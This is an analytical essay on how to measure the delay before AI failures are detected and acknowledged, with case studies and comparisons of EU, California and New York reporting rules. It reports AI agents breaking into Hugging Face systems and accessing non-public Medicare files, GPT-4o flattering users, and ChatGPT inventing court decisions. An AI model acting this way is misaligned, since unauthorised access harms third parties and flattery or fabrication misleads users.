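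A researcher who searches more sources for recent failures than for old ones could conclude that detection has become faster when only the search has improved. Kluberg and colleagues found that the delay before an outbreak was discovered fell by 5.5% a year on average, and the delay before public communication by 2.5%. Part of this may reflect the richer online record of later years. But if people in 2014 could read about an outbreak online earlier than they could have in 1996, communication really had improved. The comparison is misleading when a source was public all along but the researcher searched it only for some failures.

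Extra sources for the start date have the opposite effect, because finding an earlier start makes the measured latency longer. Kluberg and colleagues dated the start of an outbreak to the earliest known symptoms or medical visit. A medical visit could also count as discovery, so this rule can produce misleading delays of zero, and may have done so in Thailand's records. A data set of AI failures would have the same flaw if the first complaint counted as both the earliest known occurrence and the detection.

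### Two cases with different orders

The Hugging Face break-in became public before OpenAI recognised its role. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and made its first public statement the next day.

In another 2026 case, OpenAI was the first to learn of the failure. On 18 June, one of its agents, also running on an unreleased model under evaluation, opened non-public files on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the access in August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23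 September.

| Event | Hugging Face | Days from start | Medicare | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the unauthorised access | 11 July | 0 | 18 June | 0 |
| Recognition by OpenAI | 20 July | 9 | August | 44–74 |
| OpenAI informs the victim | 20 July | 9 | 10 September | 84 |
| First public report | 16 July | 5 | 23 September | 97 |
| Acknowledgement by OpenAI | 21 July | 10 | By 6 October | At most 110 |

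The range for recognition in the Medicare case covers all of August because the published accounts do not give the day. The last figure is an upper limit. It counts to 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach at a parliamentary hearing, but OpenAI may have acknowledged it publicly earlier.

News reports used figures that combine the time OpenAI took to detect a failure with the time it then took to notify those affected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counted from the break-in, but for most of that time OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. By OpenAI's dates, it informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* records Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government.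 Of the 84 days before the email, between 44 and 74 passed before OpenAI knew of the access, and it took the other 10 to 40 to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but OpenAI could have shortened the second simply by deciding to tell the government sooner.

Even the date of notification is ambiguous, because a government can overlook a developer's message. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency informed the country's cyber security centre on 15 September, so someone must have read the email by then, though perhaps not on the day it arrived.

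OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. No complaint or alert about the access led to the discovery. If the agents had not broken into Hugging Face, the access might have gone undetected for much longer.

### Does acknowledgement measure detection or candour?

Measuring latency to acknowledgement can misrepresent how quickly companies detect failures. Suppose two companies each recognise a failure on day 10, but one announces it on day 11 and the other on day 60. They detected it equally fast, yet the second would appear far slower. A company that never announced the failure would have no end date, so it would drop out of the comparison rather than appear slow. Some public records of software vulnerabilities similarly have no acknowledgement date.

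Kluberg and colleagues' data suggest that the choice between discovery and disclosure could even reverse a ranking. In the least democratic quarter of their countries, the median time was 10 days to discovery and 32.5 days to public communication. In the most democratic quarter, the medians were 17 and 23 days. The less democratic group was faster at discovery but slower to go public, as one would expect if its governments were less willing to disclose outbreaks. However, each group included fewer than 90 outbreaks, the margins of error overlap, and Kluberg and colleagues did not consider the pattern noteworthy.

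A company can be candid and still wait until a security flaw is repaired before announcing it, because an early announcement would help attackers. On 6 July, OpenAI privately told JFrog, the maker of the software store, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Few security specialists would have wanted OpenAI to tell the public first.

The argument for using acknowledgement is that it is usually the only date from the developer that outsiders can check. Anyone can read the first public statement on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI (2026) dated 21 July. OpenAI did not publish a detailed account of what it concluded on 20 July until late August, and much of the evidence is in its own records. Hugging Face can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but not when OpenAI's staff first suspected their own agents.

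The latency to acknowledgement also gives an upper limit on the latency to recognition, because a developer that publicly admits a failure has almost always recognised it by then. OpenAI's record suggests that there is no typical delay between the two that could be subtracted to get a closer estimate. In July it made a public statement one day after recognition, but over the Medicare access it took between 10 and 40 days just to inform the government concerned.

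A short latency to acknowledgement is good evidence of fast detection, because the developer must have recognised the failure at least that quickly. But a long latency is weak evidence of slow detection, because the developer may have recognised the failure early and acknowledged it late.

### What starts a legal deadline

Lawmakers also have to decide when a developer knows about a failure, because a reporting deadline needs a starting point. Three recent laws describe that starting point in different words.

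The European Union's *Article 73* (2024), part of the EU AI Act, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and medicine. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. In any case, it must report within 15 days after it "becomes aware" of the incident or, where applicable, after the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. The 15 days could therefore start before the provider knows about the incident.

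"Becomes aware" might mean learning that harm has occurred or learning that an AI system was involved. The difference would have mattered in the Hugging Face case if the article had applied, because OpenAI knew about the attack by 17 July but did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

California's SB 53, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful AI models) to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting section leaves unclear whether a developer discovers an incident when it first notices something wrong or only when it concludes that the event meets the legal definition.

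New York's RAISE Act deals with this uncertainty more directly. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Enforcement starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

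A determination is much the same as recognition, but a reasonable belief depends on what the available facts justify, so a developer cannot gain time by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The Act joins the two triggers with "or" and does not say which applies when they give different deadlines. The earlier one probably does, since the reasonable-belief test would have little effect if a developer could always wait for its own determination. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which is also the best argument for a trigger that comes before certainty.

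The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which announced the original Act, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The two periods may start at different moments, so the deadlines could be more than 12 days apart. If a developer had grounds for a reasonable belief on 1 March but "discovered" the incident only on 11 March, its deadline would be 4 March in New York and 26 March in California.

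None of these deadlines limits how long a failure can go undetected. A developer that learned of an incident two years after it happened and reported it the next day would comply with all three laws. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73, but a deadline that starts with awareness mainly encourages prompt reporting. It could also discourage a company from looking for failures, since finding one creates a duty to report it.

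The American laws also leave out most failures that users encounter. In New York, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A chatbot's flattery or an incorrect flight booking would not normally qualify.

For the incidents they do cover, the reports could give regulators fairly precise latencies. California and New York both require the reporting form to include the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it. A regulator can still work out a range from the reporting deadline. If an incident happened on 1 March and the developer reported it on 30 March, within the deadline, then in California the developer discovered it between 15 and 30 March, a latency of 14 to 29 days. In New York, the range would be 26 to 29 days.

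The public will not be able to repeat this calculation, because both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Each state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Either state could include the median latency without identifying any company, but neither law requires it.

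## Failures introduced by an update

The start date of a failure seems easiest to find when an update introduced the failure, because developers normally record when they change their systems. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list changes to the models in ChatGPT by date, so an analyst who knows which change caused a failure can take the start date from the list.

Automated monitoring sometimes catches a failure within days of the update that introduced it. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, which it had deployed less than a week earlier. The new version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". The latency from introduction to acknowledgement was therefore less than seven days, with recognition at some point between the deployment and the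 announcement. OpenAI was already counting content flags before the update, so it had a baseline and a tool that could detect a departure from it.

There was no such counter for flattery, or for the vaguer decline in quality that Claude users complained about later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a timeline of what went wrong. The date of each change is known to within about a day, but when each failure began is still debatable.

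### GPT-4o's flattery, spring 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It watched early use and read feedback over the weekend, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first posted about the problem late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and published a full account on 2 May.

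But some users had complained before the rollout. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes an 18 April post on X calling ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". On 22 April, Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, blamed a 27 March update for the chatbot's eagerness to please and described Reddit threads about the behaviour that had thousands of upvotes.

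Altman also blamed more than one update. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update* (Windows Central, 2025) quotes his 27 April post, in which he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic. In OpenAI's release notes, the last two updates before that post are dated 27 March and 25 April, and the one before them dates from January. If Altman meant "couple" literally, the failure would have started with the 27 March update, four weeks before the April one.

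| End event | Date (2025) | Days from the update of 27 March | Days from the rollout of 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's complaint on X | 18 April | 22 | −6 |
| Press report on the flattery | 22 April | 26 | −2 |
| Altman agrees with a user's complaint | 25 April | 29 | 1 |
| OpenAI can see the problem | 27 April | 31 | 3 |
| OpenAI begins to restore the previous version | 28 April | 32 | 4 |
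| First company post | 29 April | 33 | 5 |
| Full account | 2 May | 36 | 8 |

The one-day figure is probably a mistake. The Star reports that the user Altman agreed with on 25 April had written that the model was "feeling very yes-man like lately". "Lately" is an odd word for a change that had begun the day before. The exchange was more likely about the March version, in which case the latency to Altman's first public remark is 29 days.

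The 18 April complaint is probably also about the March version, although its author may have received the new version early, as part of the undated A/B test.

Complaints clearly about the April version came within days. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, opens with a list of complaints about the "new 4o" that had risen to the top of Reddit in the previous twelve hours. One contributor mentions the 25 April update and another wants a fix by "Monday morning", so the thread probably dates from the weekend of 26 and 27 April. Three days is therefore a reasonable latency from introduction to recognition for the April update's increase in flattery.

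The March flattery lasted much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that on 28 April OpenAI restored the late-March version, which Altman had just included among the updates that were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It described the restored version as more balanced, which may be true compared with the April one, but GPT-4o kept flattering some users into the summer. OpenAI replaced it as the default only in August, with the less flattering GPT-5.

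Even 27 March may be too late a start. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe emails that Altman and other leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Unless all the emails arrived in the last five days of the month, some were about an older version. They are also hard to place in a timeline that has a row for the first complaint, because the senders described the behaviour accurately but were delighted with it. Crouse notes that OpenAI's staff had already told The Verge in February that they wanted to rid ChatGPT of "empty praise".

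The further back a failure is traced, the more broadly it has to be defined. The April update sharply increased flattery, and the March update probably caused a smaller increase, but neither introduced flattery. Investigators can use the deployment log to date either increase, but not to date when the flattery began.

### When staff notice a failure before launch

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the new model was "slightly off". If their unease counts as detection, the latency is negative, because it is measured from 24 April and the testers noticed the problem before then. The exact latency is unknown because nobody has published the date of their remarks.

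Accounts also differ on how much the testers had understood. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the version felt off, because it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy.

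Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results. On OpenAI's account, the testers' unease was an internal signal that nobody had yet interpreted correctly. But if the people who approved the launch had read the Slack channel, OpenAI had recognised the failure before deploying the update, and the three days to 27 April measure how long the company took to change its mind. A few dated messages would show whether those people had read the channel before the launch.

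On either account, some staff noticed that something was wrong without the public's help. But users in the A/B test preferred the flattering version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI chose to follow these results rather than the testers' feelings.

This case is some evidence against the claim that gradual release reveals failures early. The small first step reassured OpenAI, and the problem became obvious only after the full release. One explanation, quoted by Fortune, is that users probably prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side, but find them annoying when they get them all the time. If that is right, a larger A/B test of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since said that it will let testers' judgements block a launch even when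 the A/B results look good, and that it may add an earlier phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly.

The full release mostly revealed how strongly users would object to behaviour that some of OpenAI's staff had already seen. A defender of iterative deployment can still fairly reply that the release exposed the mistake within three days, while it was easy to reverse.

A negative latency doesn't always mean that somebody knew about the failure in advance. The −6 and −2 in the table arise because the complaints were about an older version, which indicates that the start and end dates belong to different failures. The A/B test could also produce a negative latency if a user who already has the new version complains before the official rollout. In that case the start date is wrong, and an analyst should replace it with the date of the test. Only the testers' unease is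 detection before launch, and recording it as a latency of zero would wrongly attribute their finding to deployment.

### Claude's routing bug, August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that runs Claude, all of which made some answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, a date nobody disputes. Some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let it take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it shares traffic among its servers (load balancing), which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

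| End event | Date (2025) | Days from introduction (5 August) | Days from the worsening (29 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users begin to complain | Early August | 0 to 5 | −24 to −19 |
| Anthropic opens an investigation | Late August | 16 to 26 | −8 to 2 |
| Anthropic deploys a fix | 4 September | 30 | 6 |
| Notice on Anthropic's status page | 9 September | 35 | 11 |
| Postmortem | 17 September | 43 | 19 |

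In the ranges, "early August" means the days up to the 10th and "late August" means the days from the 21st. The investigation may have started a little later than the table allows. Anthropic wrote in its status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had opened an incident "last week", which suggests the first days of September. Sunday 31 August just about fits both "late August" and "last week", or Anthropic may have begun to investigate informally before it opened an incident. The notice also has two possible dates, because Anthropic posted it at 00:15 Universal Time on 9 September, when it was still the afternoon of the 8th in California.

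Anthropic does not say when it recognised this bug, but it must have done so before correcting the routing rule, and therefore at most 30 days after introducing the bug.

The choice between 43 days and 19 depends on the error rate at which a failure is said to begin. If the threshold is 0.5% of requests, this failure began on 5 August. If it is 1%, the failure began on 29 August. The change made that day contained no defect, and it would have been harmless if the system had been routing requests correctly. Anthropic's engineers could reasonably say that the bug affected fewer than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for the first 24 days.

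Those 24 days are also useful for testing the argument for gradual release. Anthropic had accidentally released a defect to a small share of its traffic first and a much larger share later, much as a cautious developer would release an update. Users began to complain during the first stage, but Anthropic did not identify the bug until after the second had begun. The comparison is imperfect because a developer running a planned release knows which users have the new version and can compare them with everyone else, while Anthropic did not know that it had two groups to compare.

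The small stage may have gone unrecognised because it produced too few extra complaints to stand out quickly. Under the alarm rule applied earlier to complaints about wrong dates, five extra complaints a day took 36 days to stand out from a normal hundred. The wait falls with the square of the number of extra complaints. If that number rises in proportion to the affected requests, going from 0.8% to 16% multiplies it by 20 and divides the wait by 400, to about two hours. Anthropic's real figures are not public, but this pattern matches its account that negative reports rose sharply on 29 August itself.

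### Why the complaints did not lead to the bug

A sudden rise in complaints shows that something is wrong, but engineers still have to find the cause. Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect the rise on 29 August with the load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance. It knew that online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to link them to particular changes in its systems.

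Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups of users first, but these checks did not detect the decline that users described. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the finished work would count such a recovery as a success, but a user who watched Claude make and correct the mistake may well have complained. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small real decline is hard to see.

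Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not freely examine the faulty answers and had trouble reproducing the bugs. Some of the delay came from a protection that most users would presumably want to keep. Anthropic proposed building tools to investigate complaints without weakening that protection.

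Users' experiences also varied, with some having problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted one another. Anthropic serves Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, using three kinds of chip. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go to the same one. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

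Two more bugs appeared while the first was still active. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. Anthropic identified this bug and reversed the change on 2 September, after eight days, compared with 30 days for the routing bug. Thai script in an English sentence is easy to notice and describe, which probably explains part of the difference. But Anthropic was also searching harder by then, so the comparison does not show how much the symptom mattered.

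Anthropic had acknowledged some of these bugs before the postmortem. The notice of 9 September covered the routing bug and a bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. Willison (2025) points out that Anthropic had previously reported serving bugs that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. That duration fits the period from 25 to 28 August, when stray characters appeared in those two models according to the postmortem. If this was the same bug, its latency to acknowledgement was shorter than the others', and a single figure for "the Claude incident" would hide the difference.

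### A fault hidden by a workaround

The bug in Haiku 3.5 is the hardest of the three to date, because Anthropic released it by repairing something else.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software chooses among the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Its engineers deployed a workaround.

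In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers traced the problem to rounding. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, used 16-bit numbers for some calculations and more precise 32-bit numbers for others. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token disappeared. The engineers rewrote the code to prevent this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

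But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, which began to affect users once the workaround was removed. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about unlikely tokens, which hardly matter. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

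| Start event | Date | Days to the rollback on Haiku 3.5 (4 September 2025) | Days to the postmortem (17 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty method enters Anthropic's system | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic deploys the workaround | December 2024 | 247 to 277 | 260 to 290 |
| Anthropic removes the workaround | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 9 or 10 | 22 or 23 |

The last row has two dates because Anthropic's postmortem gives 25 August in its summary of the bug and 26 August in its technical explanation. The later date has more support. The postmortem's timeline mentions deployments on "August 25 and 26" for the second and third bugs, and the bug that produced stray characters accounts for the 25th, which suggests the 26th for this one. Anthropic's status notice also gives 26 August, although it dates the end of the problem to 5 September rather than the 4th. A rollout that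 ran past midnight could explain either discrepancy. An error of one day is about a tenth of the latency.

The larger question is which event introduced the failure. One answer is Anthropic's first use of the approximate method with that compiler, whenever that was, because the compiler bug made the method unreliable. Another is the end of the workaround, which was part of the deployed system and kept the system as a whole from making this mistake while it was in place.

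It is better to measure detection latency from the first change after which the wrong behaviour could reach a user. For the compiler bug, that change was the removal of the workaround. For the routing bug, the date is 5 August, because misrouted requests reached users from that day and the load-balancing change only made them more common. This rule also avoids blaming users for failing to report a fault they could not have encountered.

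The rule has a gap in this case. If Anthropic was already using the approximate method before December 2024, the fault could have reached users then, with no workaround in place, and the date of introduction would be earlier than the first date in the table. The longer interval is the right measure of how long a thorough tester would have had to find the fault, because an engineer who had tested the approximate method by itself in the spring of 2025 might have found it.

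Cases like this suggest that failures can be hard to date even with a deployment log. The log may well have an entry for the right day, but the entry describes an improvement. Anthropic deployed the August code to improve the way Claude selects tokens. OpenAI's entry for 25 April describes a GPT-4o that was better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". An analyst looking for the source of a failure has to match dates and symptoms, because no entry will look like a mistake.

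The end date is no simpler to define, because the compiler bug affected models differently. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September, 17 days after the likelier start date. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution. Anthropic had stated in its 9 September status notice that the bug affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but eight days later it said only that the bug could have affected them.

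The first deliberate reproduction of a failure is often a good marker of when it was recognized, but there was none for Sonnet 4. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. The bug's first occurrence in that model is also unconfirmed, so both dates needed to measure detection latency are missing.

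### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic published a similar account on 23 April 2026, after users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes and dated each one.

| Change | Introduced (2026) | Reversed or fixed | Days to the fix | Days to the postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons for less time by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | 50 |
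| Claude loses its earlier reasoning after a long pause | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | 28 |
| An instruction tells Claude to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | 7 |

These dates are more precise than those of 2025, but the complaints are harder to attribute to a particular change. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before making the second and third changes. If the start of the investigation counts as detection, the latency for the 26 March change is at best about minus 16 days. Either the first change or complaints unrelated to any of the three must have prompted the investigation.

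InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports six weeks of complaints, but Willison (2026) wrote on 24 April that they had lasted two months. If so, they began in late February, before Anthropic had made any of the changes.

A press report can also be matched to the wrong update. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had dealt with the first two changes and two days before it made the third. Some users may still have been running an older version of Claude Code, and people often keep complaining after a repair. An analyst who matched the report to the nearest update would choose the one of 16 April and get a latency of minus two days.

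The change of 4 March was deliberate, not a bug. Some users had found that Claude thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze, so Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained why in a message inside the product. Its tests had shown that answers would be much faster but slightly less intelligent, so it knew about the lower quality on the day it made the change. After 34 days and many complaints, it decided that this had been "the wrong tradeoff". As with GPT-4o, the interval measures how long the developer took to accept users' judgement of something its staff had already observed.

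The second change did contain a bug. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software cleared it again at every later step. Claude therefore forgot why it was taking its actions. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which suppressed it in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. Many users therefore met a failure that Anthropic's staff mostly did not see, whereas the December workaround had protected users from a fault. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, which accounts for about half of the 15 days.

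Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to see whether either would have caught the mistake. Opus 4.7 found it when it also had access to the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until 16 April, so this result does not show that it could have prevented the failure in March.

The third change had the shortest latency, mainly because Anthropic was already investigating the earlier complaints. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing any decline. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests on the results. One test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction with the release of 20 April. Without that investigation, the instruction might have stayed in place much longer.

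After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve its users. Yet in March 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described. The 2025 bugs were in the servers and the 2026 bugs were in the Claude Code product, so the new checks may have worked as intended but not covered the part that failed. In both years, Anthropic credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the causes.

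## Failures present from release

Developers announce most launches publicly, so outsiders can usually find the start date of a failure that was present from release. They don't need the deployment records that OpenAI and Anthropic used to date their updates. For example, ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3* (2022) reported that day that the chatbot still made things up.

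The release date is a questionable starting point, though, if the aim is to measure how well people notice failures, because the measurement then includes time when a fault is dormant and nobody could notice it. Customers had access to the travel assistant for 826 days before any of them asked for a leap-day flight, and those days make up three-quarters of its latency from first exposure. Measuring from release also includes time when a system has few users, which distorts comparisons between a cautious release and a large one.

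### A small pilot and a mass product

Suppose two companies release the same assistant, which gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests. One company runs a pilot with expert users, who make 500 requests a day and report half of the failures they meet. The other releases to the public, who make 10 million requests a day and report one failure in a thousand. The waiting-time formulas give these averages:

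| | Pilot | Mass product |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first occurrence | 200 days | 14 minutes |
| First occurrence to first complaint | 200 days | 10 days |
| Release to first complaint | 400 days | 10 days |
| Failures up to the first complaint | 2 | 1,000 |
| Requests up to the first complaint | 200,000 | 100 million |

Detection takes 40 times as many days in the pilot as in the mass product when counted from release, and 20 times as many when counted from the first occurrence. But the pilot produces two dangerous answers before somebody complains, while the mass product produces a thousand. Ranking the companies by days to detection therefore puts the safer release last under either start date, while ranking them by requests to detection puts it first.

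This is only limited support for pilots, because if the pilot lasts 90 days, it will end without a complaint about four times in five, and the failure will then reach the public. Those 90 days count towards the latency from introduction, but the pilot handles only 45,000 requests in that time, as many as the mass product handles in under seven minutes.

About a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days of its launch, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. The release date is therefore a good substitute for the date when its common failures first occurred. For ChatGPT's best-known failure, deciding what the failure was is harder than dating its first occurrence.

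### A failure announced at launch

OpenAI (2022) listed five limitations of ChatGPT at launch. The first was that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI gave three reasons why this would be hard to fix. Reinforcement learning, one stage of training, rewards a model for good answers, but OpenAI had no source of truth to check the answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Examples written by people could also teach it the wrong lesson, because a person may confidently answer a question when the model lacks the knowledge to do so and should admit it.

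The latency from release to acknowledgement was zero days. OpenAI had recognised the problem before release, so the latency to recognition was negative, and the discovery should not be credited to deployment.

A few months later, a lawyer found out about the problem through a New York court case. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. On 13 January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at Mata's law firm, asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would help Mata's case. ChatGPT invented several, and Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca cited them in a filing on 1 March.

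According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. Castel ordered LoDuca on 11 and 12 April to produce copies, and on 25 April LoDuca supplied what purported to be copies or excerpts of all but one. On 4 May Castel ordered him to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, as the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported.

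Other users had already noticed that ChatGPT invented academic references. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022) reproduces a Hacker News post by the user msravi, who asked ChatGPT for reading on the mathematics of lists and found that every title and link in the answer was fictitious. The database dates the post only to 2022, so it appeared at most 31 days after ChatGPT's launch.

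| Failure | End event | Date | Days from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | OpenAI's launch post | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| Invented references | A user's public post | By 31 December 2022 | At most 31 |
| Invented case law | Avianca's lawyers cannot find the cases | 15 March 2023 | 105 |
| Invented case law | Schwartz names ChatGPT as the source | 25 May 2023 | 176 |
| Invented case law | Castel imposes the fine | 22 June 2023 | 204 |

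The figures for invented case law are upper limits, because someone else may have noticed a fictitious case earlier. Castel called the situation unprecedented, and *Mata* is among the earliest entries in Charlotin's database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database dates *Mata* to the decision of 22 June, 113 days after the filing, so an analyst who took start dates from it would have to move them back by months.

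Dating the first occurrence is harder still. Schwartz was answering a motion of 13 January, so ChatGPT must have invented the cases between then and 1 March. The latency to his admission on 25 May was therefore 85 to 132 days. But ChatGPT had a million users in its first days, so it had probably invented a court decision for someone else long before Schwartz asked.

Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. Castel thought he might have searched before the 1 March filing or only before the 25 April one. If he searched before the 1 March filing, then Schwartz, the user, was the first to see a sign of the failure, and he ignored it.

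#### One failure or two?

The case for a latency of zero is that OpenAI had already warned of plausible but incorrect answers, and a fictitious court decision is one. It has the same cause as the others, because a language model produces likely text whether or not it is true. Counting each subject separately would also create an endless series of "new" failures, such as invented case law, invented recipes and invented train times. One reply to msravi's post made much the same point by quoting OpenAI's list of limitations.

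However, a lawyer who read OpenAI's warning could easily have expected mistakes about the law rather than a complete fake judgment. The fake *Varghese* decision had a docket number, the names of three real judges and citations to further decisions, several of them also fictitious. Schwartz told the court that he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case, though Castel did not believe everything he said about when he began to have doubts.

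Accepting broad warnings as detections would also make latency meaningless. Besides wrong answers, OpenAI's list covered sensitivity to the wording of questions, wordiness, guessing at what users meant, and harmful or biased responses. Most complaints about a chatbot fit one of these categories. If each warning counted as detecting everything it covered, ChatGPT would have had almost no undetected failures on its first day. Yet OpenAI evidently expected to find more, since it invited feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of" and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

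The same-mitigation test gives some support to a separate clock. Software that looks up every reference before the user sees it would catch fictitious cases and papers, but not a wrong date or an arithmetic mistake. The test therefore counts invented references, including invented case law, as a distinct failure. If the software checked only court decisions, the test would count invented cases and invented papers as separate failures.

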